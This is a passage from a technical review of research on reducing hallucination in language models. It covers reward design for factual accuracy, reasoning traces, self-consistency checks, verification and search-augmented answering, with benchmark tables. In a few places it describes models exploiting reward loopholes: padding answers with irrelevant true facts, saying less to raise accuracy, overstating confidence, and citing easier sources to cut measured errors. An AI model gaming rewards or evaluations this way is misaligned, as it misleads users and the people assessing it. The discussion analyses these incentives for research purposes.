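The first term alone encourages a model to say less. An answer with 50 claims, 45 of them true, scores 45/51, or 0.88. An answer with only ten claims, all true, scores 10/11, or 0.91, although it gives 35 fewer facts. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being true is higher than the current score. If an answer already scores 0.88, adding a claim that is 85% likely to be true therefore lowers the expected score.

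The second term rewards detail. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the long answer scores 1.27 in total and the short one 1.15. With λ = 0.01, the short answer still scores slightly higher. But rewarding detail creates another loophole, because true claims count even if they are irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law without giving any details about his work. The third term is meant to discourage such answers.

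The team first briefly trained Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning on its own most accurate answers, then with several versions of this reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45% | – |
| Accuracy only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 70% | 44% |
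| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 75% | 37% |
| Accuracy and preference | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68% | 54% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67% | 52% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67% | 46% |

The version rewarded for accuracy and detail scored best on truthfulness but gave the least useful answers. Chen and colleagues found that it added general statements that were correct but less relevant. For their main version, they chose to reward accuracy and preference, with no separate reward for detail. This version still produced more true claims than the original model and half as many false ones.

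Rewarding accuracy alone did not make answers less detailed in this comparison, even though it gave the model an incentive to say less. Answers did become less detailed in the supervised stage before it, which raised the share of true claims from 45% to 56% but cut their number from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO after the supervised stage raised the share to 68%, almost the same as GRPO with accuracy and preference. But the judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 38% of the time. Comparing only the share of true claims would therefore miss the difference between the DPO and GRPO models.

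The team used VeriScore for both training and final evaluation, though it ran on different language models, and no human checked the results. The trained model may therefore have learned some of VeriScore's biases as well as becoming more accurate. It also remained unreliable about people. VeriScore could confirm only 47% of the claims in its biographies, up from 26%.

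## Reasoning and self-checking before the answer

What a model writes before its answer can also change the answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation and more text to draw on without changing its weights. These steps are called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models, mostly on mathematics and code, to write a long trace before they answer.

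It is easy to see why reasoning before answering helps with some questions. Spelling "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter turns one hard question into several easy ones. A reasoning trace can also expose a conflict between two statements, such as a death that comes before a birth. It is less obvious why reasoning should help with someone's birthday, which has no steps to work through.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) considers three explanations for why a reasoning trace can help a model answer correctly. The trace may only make the answers more varied, so that a few are right by luck. It may allow the model to derive an answer it hasn't stored. For example, a model asked about an early Oasis concert could get from Manchester, where the band formed, to the Boardwalk, a club there that hosted new bands. Or the trace may help the model reach a fact that it has stored but can't produce directly.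 The paper argues that the third effect is the main one.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested the effect of reasoning on two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with reasoning on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both sets, and in some cases almost doubled it.

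Part of the gain came from computation alone. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% on a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The filler never matched real reasoning, and its benefit on the SimpleQA questions declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

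The rest came from related facts. The team extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the model with reasoning turned off. The facts worked better than filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered Jitari Malla without reasoning and named the seventh king when given filler. When given a list of the earlier kings, it correctly answered Birendra.

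Reasoning models don't necessarily make the best use of this effect. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added an instruction to think step by step. Such models don't need this instruction for mathematics, but it improved the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions. Reinforcement learning on factual questions can also improve recall.

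### How a trace leads to a wrong answer

The facts a model recalls while reasoning toward an answer may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in every reasoning trace. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of traces with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On the other question set, the shares were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but the team still found a gap in accuracy when they compared traces for the same question.

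In a simulated system that kept only reasoning traces whose stated facts were all true, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on the SimpleQA questions and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other set. The gains are modest and depend on a checker with web access.

A long reasoning trace can also end in a guess and make it look better supported than it is. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle in which one of a set of consecutive whole numbers is erased from a blackboard, and the rest have an average of 35 7/17. The original puzzle says that the numbers start at 1, but the researchers removed this detail. Their model assumed that there were 18 numbers and calculated that the erased one was 37. The arithmetic is right, since the numbers could be 27 to 44 with 37 missing. But they could also be 18 to 52 with 21 missing, so the puzzle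 has no single answer.

Strong associations can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues, whose questions about similar scientists came up under fine-tuning, also tested everyday choices. One of their examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to be there. Their theory compares the probability of the tempting answer with that of the right one:

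P(tempting) / P(right) ≳ (f₁/f₂) × (c₁/c₂)

- f₁ and f₂ are how often the tempting and the relevant associations occur in the pretraining text.
- c₁ and c₂ are how strongly each association, once active, leads to its own answer.

If the first association is 20 times as common as the second and both are equally strong, the model favours walking by about 20 to 1. But the formula assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between them. A reasoning trace that includes "the car must be at the car wash" could shift it. The theory therefore describes what happens when a model fails to use the decisive detail, and it leaves open whether reasoning can help.

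On 500 questions of this kind, Gemini chose wrongly 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Since the team built the questions around such traps, these rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

### Sampling several answers and comparing them

The simplest self-check relies on the fact that invented answers tend to vary:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, independently.
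2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Give the answer from the largest group, or abstain if that group is too small.

Suppose a program samples ten answers and requires at least seven to agree. The results below are invented to illustrate three cases.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A composer's birth year, which the model has stored | 1874 eight times, 1847 and 1878 once each | Answers 1874, correctly |
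| A birth year missing from the training data | Ten different years | Abstains |
| Walk or drive to the car wash? | "Walk" ten times | Answers "walk", wrongly |

The car wash question has the highest agreement among sampled answers, but the most common answer is wrong. Sampling measures how strongly a model favours an answer, and a model can strongly favour a wrong one. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) points out that a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and state it with confidence.

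Taking a majority vote over more samples makes the answer a model gives most often more likely to win, whether or not it is true. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 samples is right about 75% of the time, but if it gives the right one only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 25% of the time.

A model that abstains when its sampled answers differ will filter out most random guesses, but not errors it makes consistently. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 birthday questions correctly, gives the same wrong date every time for each of another 10, and guesses at random on the other 30. Without a check, it makes about 40 errors. If it answers only when two samples agree, it makes about 10, and taking a hundred samples would not remove those 10. Errors also remained in the SimpleQA case study, which required two answers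 to agree.

Huang describes conformal methods, which use a calibration set of questions with known answers to choose an agreement threshold that keeps a specified kind of error below a target rate. One version splits a long draft into claims and removes the least certain ones until the remainder meets the target, which can leave very little information. The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the calibration set, but not for any single answer.

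### Checking a draft with separate questions

Sampling ten long reports and comparing every claim would be expensive. Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, instead checks the claims in one draft:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers these questions separately from the draft.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

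The third step matters most because a model that checks a claim while rereading its own draft is likely to follow the draft's wording. If the draft wrongly puts a scientist's birth in Vienna, a separate question about her birthplace gives the model another chance to answer "Graz". The scientist questions, where models often knew the relevant facts but still chose the wrong person, suggest that this should work when the model has stored the right fact. If it has stored the wrong birthplace, the check will probably confirm the error. Huang lists this reliance on the same knowledge for drafting and checking as the method's main limitation.

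The extra work grows with the number of claims. A draft with ten claims and one question for each needs 13 runs of the model: one for the draft, one to write the questions, ten to answer them and one for the revision. The ten answers are short and can run at the same time, so the whole process takes much less than 13 times as long as the draft alone.

#### Structured reasoning with code

Another approach constrains the steps a model takes before it answers. In *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Structured Reasoning*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a request into smaller tasks and use code to explore a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. What the code finds then constrains the reasoning the model writes.

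Adding the code module reportedly raised accuracy on WebQSP, a set of web questions, from 82.4% to 99.3%. The 99.3% is the share of questions for which the first-ranked answer was correct, but the same system reportedly had a correct answer among its top five for only 95.3% of questions. This is impossible, because the top five include the first. The results with the code module contain the same contradiction on all five datasets, so they provide no reliable evidence that the method works. Even if the figures were sound, it would be hard to separate the benefit of structured reasoning from that of the outside database.

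### How long to think

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning trace, peaks and then falls. Wrong answers often come with longer traces than correct ones. Models also tend to write too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. When a question lacks essential information, they may detect this early but keep generating guesses about what the user meant.

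*HalluWorld* (2026) measured the hallucination rates of two recent commercial models at different thinking budgets. It scored answers against a reference model of an artificial world, so the results concern reasoning about that world more than recall of real facts. The table shows the overall rate and the rate on questions about causes.

| Thinking budget | GPT-5.5, all questions | GPT-5.5, causes | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, causes |
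|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 24.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Low | 5.0% | 25.9% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| High | 4.8% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 25.9% |
| Maximum | – | – | 8.1% | 27.1% |

The thinking budget made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated slightly more with thinking, mainly on the questions about causes, and most of the increase appeared at the lowest budget. A user who pays for the highest setting therefore can't assume it will reduce hallucinations.

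A system could instead adjust the amount of work to each question. One simple rule is to sample two answers, stop if they agree, and otherwise sample eight more. If the model gives the same answer 90% of the time, two samples agree at least 81% of the time, and the average is at most 0.81 × 2 + 0.19 × 10, or about 3.5 samples. If its most common answer has a probability of only 30% and the rest are scattered, the average is about 9.3. The rule therefore uses more samples on uncertain questions, but it stops after two whenever both samples share the same error, and those mistakes are the hardest to notice.

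### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Much of this debate began in 2025, when OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini included results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. Willison (2025), who reproduced the figures on his blog, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures. The other columns follow if both figures are shares of all questions. They can't both be shares of attempted answers, because they don't add up to 100%.

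| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong, of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | −12 |

The hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3, but accuracy also rose. Per hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. That makes o3 the better model only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a correct one. The smaller o4-mini was worse than o1 on both measures. All three are reasoning models, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning itself increases hallucination.

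#### The training before the test

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. It groups the reasoning models by how they were trained to reason: supervised fine-tuning on example reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy for two pairs of models of each type, with one model's score on each side of the arrow.

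| Reasoning training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Examples, then reinforcement | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
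| Examples only | Llama 3.1 8B → DeepSeek distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Examples only | Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek distilled version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests. The others mostly got worse, perhaps because their traces more often repeated the same flawed idea in different words. Those with reinforcement learning alone also gave final answers that contradicted their own traces. These results measure only accuracy, which can rise even if errors do too. Some pairs also differ in more than the reasoning stage. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was trained from the base version of V3, which the team couldn't run.

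The two-stage result isn't settled either. Hu and colleagues' survey cites work by Li and Ng in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination, even after supervised fine-tuning. Answer length also matters. DeepSeek-R1 beat V3 on these short questions but did worse in Chen and colleagues' test of long answers.

#### Questions without an answer

The evidence against reasoning models is stronger when the right response is to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on false premises, while others omit necessary details, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much of a drug to give it and the dose is prescribed per kilogram. A clarifying question counts as an abstention.

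Two reasoning models, a distilled Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often made up details missing from the question and gave firm answers even when their reasoning traces contained doubts. Allowing longer traces improved accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally reduced abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but don't include this in their answers.

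The distilled Llama had learned to reason only from examples, and this kind of training also lowered its SimpleQA accuracy in the Yao team's comparison. But Kirichenko and colleagues also tested successive versions of another model, Tülu 3, and found that its final training stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduced abstention. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels in 88% of a sample, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

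*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about invented terms and entities. Reasoning models were more likely than other models to abstain when asked whether such a thing existed, but much more likely to hallucinate when asked about its meaning, date or place. A question that assumes the thing exists evidently doesn't prompt the same caution. A larger thinking budget did not raise the hallucination rate, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at the medium setting than at the low one. However, its reasoning traces often exceeded the token limit at the medium and high settings, which complicates the comparison.

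#### What training rewarded

Song and colleagues tested the effect of the reward directly by training four small open models with reinforcement learning on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so this reply never earned a reward. After training, the models refused between 0% and 16% of unanswerable questions across three test sets, and in most cases 2% or less.

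The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. The model earned 1 point for correctly solving an answerable problem or for responding "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Trained on answerable problems | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, unanswerable word problems | 1% | 81% |
| Refused, unanswerable factual questions | 1% | 94% |
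| Correct, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 88% |
| Correct, MATH-500 | 70% | 70% |
| Correct, AMC 2023 (competition problems) | 55% | 47% |

Two other models of about the same size improved similarly. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. As with R-Tuning, the 94% may partly reflect indiscriminate refusal, because none of the tests with answerable questions was about facts.

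This reward teaches a model to recognise defective questions more than to admit gaps in its knowledge. Refusing an answerable problem earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. If u is the probability that a problem is unanswerable and p is the chance of solving it otherwise, the expected reward is u for refusing and (1 − u)p for answering. When u is 10%, answering has the higher expected reward whenever p is above about 11%. The ternary reward, by contrast, encourages abstention on answerable questions too.

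The studies' results therefore differ partly because they test different skills. Reasoning can improve recall of stored facts, which raises accuracy on trivia. If training never rewards abstention, the same models also answer questions they should decline. The scientist questions test whether a model uses a decisive detail in the prompt. A reasoning model's results on one of these tasks are a poor predictor of its results on the others.

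### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

A reward based only on the final answer gives the same credit to sound reasoning and to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, tried to reward the reasoning trace as well. They built on work by Yoon's team, which found that writing a chain of thought improved calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their GRPO reward was based on correct format, confidence and sudden uncertainty in the trace.

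For the last part, the program calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position. It finds the highest value and measures how many standard deviations this lies above the average for the trace. The penalty is the amount by which this number exceeds 1.5. The reward for confidence is

(2c − 1) × (2q − 1)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1.

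Neither part checks whether a step is true. A model can make a false statement without any spike in entropy, and it may be uncertain only because several wordings would be equally good. Unlike Damani's Brier reward, the confidence reward also favors stating complete confidence when the chance of being right is above half and none when it is below. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.04 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

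Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 100 mathematics problems and tested it on 100 others. Accuracy rose from 34% to 37%, a difference of three questions that could easily be due to chance, although they call it statistically significant. The share of responses in the right format also rose, from 52% to 96%, which may explain some of the gain. Reported calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.19, but the first figure exceeds the average gap between confidence and correctness (0.38), which is impossible if both come from the same answers. This small prototype doesn't establish that rewarding stable reasoning reduces hallucination.

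Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding reasoning traces that contain facts a checker can verify. Their selection experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, but they didn't train a model this way.

### Can a model correct itself without outside information?

A common objection to all these methods is that a second attempt uses the same weights, so it has no new evidence. If the model has stored a wrong date, it will check its answer against that same wrong date. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which another attempt without outside feedback preserved errors or introduced new ones. Hu and colleagues' survey reports that when reasoning models reflect on an answer, they rarely change it.

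A check that fixes some errors can still lower accuracy overall. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the check corrects 20% of the wrong ones but makes 10% of the right ones wrong. The model gains 6 correct answers and loses 7. Huang therefore recommends counting corrections and new errors separately.

A model's first answer may not use everything it has stored. In the experiments, filler and related facts improved recall without any outside source, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed, but only if the fact is in the weights.

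A model also doesn't need the right answer to withhold a wrong one. Suppose the model in the example abstains when the check flags an answer, instead of rewriting it. If the check flags 18 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones, the model ends up with 63 correct answers, 12 errors and 25 abstentions. Its net score rises from 40 to 51, although the check supplied no new facts. This is why comparing two answers worked in the SimpleQA study. Catching errors that the model repeats every time requires evidence from another source, such as a document, a calculation or a search.

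## Letting the model decide when to search

The basic way to give a model outside evidence is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever searches a collection such as Wikipedia for the passages most relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Some retrievers match keywords. Others compute an embedding for the question and for every passage, then pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. In both cases the system searches once, whether or not the model needs outside evidence.

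One search is often enough to find a birthday, but it works less well for "Why did the founder of Versus die?", because the system has to find out who founded Versus before it can look up the cause of death. In dynamic retrieval, the model therefore decides as it works whether to search, what to search for, whether the results are good enough and when to stop.

### Searching when the next sentence is uncertain

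Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced an early method called FLARE, which uses the model's own token probabilities to decide when to search:

1. The model writes a provisional next sentence without any retrieved documents.
2. If every token in the sentence has a probability of at least θ, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, the program turns the sentence into a query and retrieves documents, and the model rewrites the sentence with the documents in its prompt.
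4. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

With θ = 0 the system never searches, and with θ = 1 it searches for every sentence.

An error in the provisional sentence may mislead the search. For example, if the sentence wrongly says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, searching for the whole sentence may return pages about Pennsylvania. FLARE therefore either removes the improbable tokens from the query or has another model write a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Both worked about equally well.

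The team tested FLARE with a GPT-3.5 model on up to 500 questions per dataset. The table shows accuracy on questions that require combining two facts (2WikiMultihopQA), yes/no questions that need common sense (StrategyQA), and ambiguous questions with a hint about the ambiguity (ASQA).

| When the system searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2% | 72.9% | 40.1% |
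| Once, for the question | 39.4% | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| At every sentence, for the previous sentence | 39.0% | 71.0% | 44.7% |
| When the next sentence is uncertain (FLARE) | 51.0% | 77.3% | 46.2% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, most of FLARE's lead came from better queries. Searching at every sentence reached 48.8% accuracy when the query was the full next sentence instead of the previous one. Accuracy stopped rising once the system ran a search for about 60% of sentences, so further searches only added computation.

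Unnecessary searches lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a dataset with questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. Searching once for each question reduced accuracy by more than four points, and FLARE's own accuracy also fell when it searched for more than half of the sentences. Jiang and colleagues suggest that needless documents add noise. They found no significant gain from FLARE on two other datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of in-depth answers to open questions.

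The trigger works only if the model gives low probabilities where it lacks knowledge. Probabilities can also be low because several wordings would fit, which triggers an unnecessary search. A wrong date with a high probability is more serious, because the system then doesn't search. FLARE relies on evidence that large models are well calibrated, but the GPT-4 charts described earlier showed worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

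### Learning the decision from examples

Developers can also train a model to decide. *Self-RAG* (2023), by Asai and colleagues, adds special markers to the model's vocabulary, which the model learns to produce along with ordinary text. They record four judgements:

- whether to retrieve passages now
- whether a retrieved passage is relevant
- whether the passage supports the new text fully, partially or not at all
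- whether the response is useful overall

*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) summarises the two stages of *Self-RAG*'s training. First, a separate critic model inserts the markers into more than 150,000 example responses. The main model then learns to predict the markers, so it doesn't need the critic when it answers questions. If it produces the retrieval marker, the system fetches up to ten passages, processes them in parallel and uses the other markers to choose the best continuation.

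This lets the system reject a poor passage, a step FLARE lacks. But before training, the critic marks where the main model should search without testing which facts that model has stored. Kang and colleagues' "I don't know" labels worked only when they matched the gaps in a particular model's knowledge, and the same may be true of search labels. The main model also grades its own use of a passage, so it may misread the passage and then judge what it wrote to be supported.

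Corrective RAG, a related method (not to be confused with the CRAG question set), uses a separate evaluator to do the grading. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the evaluator marks each retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If at least one is correct, the system removes irrelevant sentences and uses the rest to answer. If none are correct, it searches the web instead.

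### Rewarding searches that lead to correct answers

Supervised methods such as *Self-RAG* need many good examples of when and how to search. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that such examples are hard to produce in large numbers and describes reinforcement learning as an alternative that needs only the correct final answers.

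*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a widely used version of this approach, tells the model in the prompt that it can search any number of times. The model reasons first and then writes either a query or a final answer between special markers. If it writes a query, the program pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then reasons about the passages and repeats the process until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

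The resulting text mixes the model's words with retrieved passages. Training on all of it would also adjust the probabilities of passages the model didn't write, so Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved tokens from the training objective. This raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1% in their larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

They trained the models on NQ and HotpotQA, and tested them on these and five other question sets. All the methods with search used the same retriever and 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

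| Method | NQ, 7B model | MuSiQue, 7B model | Average of seven sets, 7B model | Average of seven sets, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.4% | 3.1% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| One search for the question | 34.9% | 5.8% | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (Search-o1) | 15.1% | 5.8% | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7% | 8.3% | 27.6% | 22.9% |
| Search-R1, from the base model | 48.0% | 19.6% | 43.1% | 30.3% |
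| Search-R1, from the instruction-tuned model | 39.3% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 32.5% |

The 7B model did much worse when prompted to decide when to search than when it always searched once. After training, it did much better when it decided for itself than with a single search, especially on MuSiQue, where questions combine several facts. The 3B model gained less. Its base version scored 4.9% on MuSiQue, compared with 4.7% for a single search.

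The main results come from PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward, whereas GRPO compares answers within a group. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many training steps. PPO was more accurate with the 7B base model, and GRPO with the instruction-tuned one. *ReSearch* (2025) also used GRPO to teach a model when to search, again without examples of reasoning steps.

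Jin and colleagues' reward doesn't penalize searches, and the 7B model searched more often as training went on. A small deduction for each query would address this. The reward also gives abstentions the same zero as wrong answers, which encourages the model to guess when a search fails. TruthRL's ternary reward would address that problem. It greatly reduced errors when the model received documents, but in those experiments the model didn't choose its own searches. Jin and colleagues suggest that future systems could adjust retrieval to the model's uncertainty.

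### How much search helps with long answers

With web search, models can nearly solve some tests of short facts. *HalluHard* cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search, and about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. *HalluHard*'s own test, which asks for long answers with a citation for each factual claim, is much harder, even for the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search.

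The table gives hallucination rates without search, then with search after the arrow. The last two rows show the two kinds of failure on the research questions separately, though one claim can have both.

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
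| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |
| Research: reference wrong or not found | 38.6% → 7.0% | 28.1% → 6.4% |
| Research: source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% → 29.5% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

The averages combine two measures, shares of whole responses for coding and shares of claims for the rest. Search raised the rate in two cells, but the increases are small enough to be due to chance.

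With search, both models nearly always cited real sources for the research questions, and the remaining errors were mostly claims that the source didn't support. GPT-5.2's overall error rate was 52.6% and its rate of unsupported content was 51.6%, so almost none of its errors were purely wrong references. One reason for the unsupported claims is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains much of the difference between them. A model can therefore lower its error rate by citing pages that are easier to read, even if a specialist would prefer the paper.

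Models also have trouble answering from documents they have been given. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory, 73.2% with web search and 62.1% from supplied documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, 83.8% and 69.0%. Each part of the benchmark uses different questions, so the scores don't show that searching is easier than reading a supplied document.

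A search tool also can't help if the model doesn't use it. In a separate experiment, *HalluHard* asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Without search, the models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. *HalluHard* suggests that obscure items may leave a few traces in the training data, enough to encourage a guess. If so, a model may skip a search on the questions where it would be most useful.

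### Checking a citation against its source

In one example from *HalluHard*, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but it says that the reference answers should not change over time. To find such errors, the evaluator has to read the source:

1. A language model extracts individual claims from the response, each with its citation. The evaluation samples five claims per response.
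2. Another step writes search queries for each claim and collects five candidate sources at a time. It can repeat this up to five times and stops when the evidence seems sufficient.
3. The program downloads the full text of the most useful sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
4. It uses embeddings to select the most relevant parts, about 1,500 words in total.
5. A judge model decides whether the reference exists as cited and whether its content supports the whole claim. A claim with only partial support counts as a hallucination.
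6. If the judge can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

An older method, SAFE, reads only the short snippets on the results page, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote. *HalluHard* compared both methods with two people who annotated about 120 claims. The new judge agreed with the human consensus on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, and SAFE agreed 81.8% of the time. The two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time before settling their differences. Because the new judge differed from the consensus on about one decision in eight, a rate of 30.2% could easily be a few points too high or too low.

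Developers can also train models to cite better without human labels. Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, describes SelfCite, which removes the cited sentences from the context and measures how much less probable the model's statement becomes. It then keeps only the cited sentences and measures how much of the original probability remains. The reward is the sum of the two results, so a citation scores well if the cited sentences are both necessary and sufficient for the model to produce the statement.

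This measures what the model relied on, which may differ from what a reader would accept as support. For instance, if the model has memorised a fact, removing the sentence that states it may hardly change the probability, even though the citation is good.

### One question from search to answer

Suppose a user asks when the museum in Velmar, an invented town, opened to visitors. The society that runs it founded the museum in 1931 but opened it in 1934. A good run could go as follows:

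1. **Deciding.** The model's best guess is 1931, with a probability of 55%, so it searches.
2. **Searching.** It asks for the year the museum opened to visitors and leaves its guess out of the query.
3. **Comparing sources.** The results include a travel blog that gives 1931 as the opening year and a page from the town archive. The model opens the archive page because it is closer to the original records.
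4. **Reading.** The page gives both dates, and the model takes the one for the opening.
5. **Checking and answering.** The model compares its draft with the page, answers "1934" and cites the archive. If the archive page had failed to load, it would have searched again or abstained, since it had no good reason to trust the blog.

The table shows how the same question could go wrong.

| Failure | What the user receives | How an evaluator could find it |
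|---|---|---|
| The model gives 1931 a probability of 95% and doesn't search | "1931", without a source | The log contains no search, and the answer is wrong |
| It trusts the blog | "1931", citing the blog | Another source disagrees, but the citation check passes |
| It takes the founding date from the archive page | "1931", citing the archive | The full page doesn't support the sentence |
| It finds 1934 in the archive but cites the blog | "1934", citing the blog | The citation check fails, although the answer is correct |
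| It stops after the first result and abstains | "I don't know" | The log shows that it never opened the archive page |

An accuracy test would count the first three answers as the same error, though each needs a different fix. The answer based on the blog would pass *HalluHard*'s check, which tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the source is right. Evaluators therefore need known answers, a citation check and a record of the model's searches.

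### Always searching or searching when unsure

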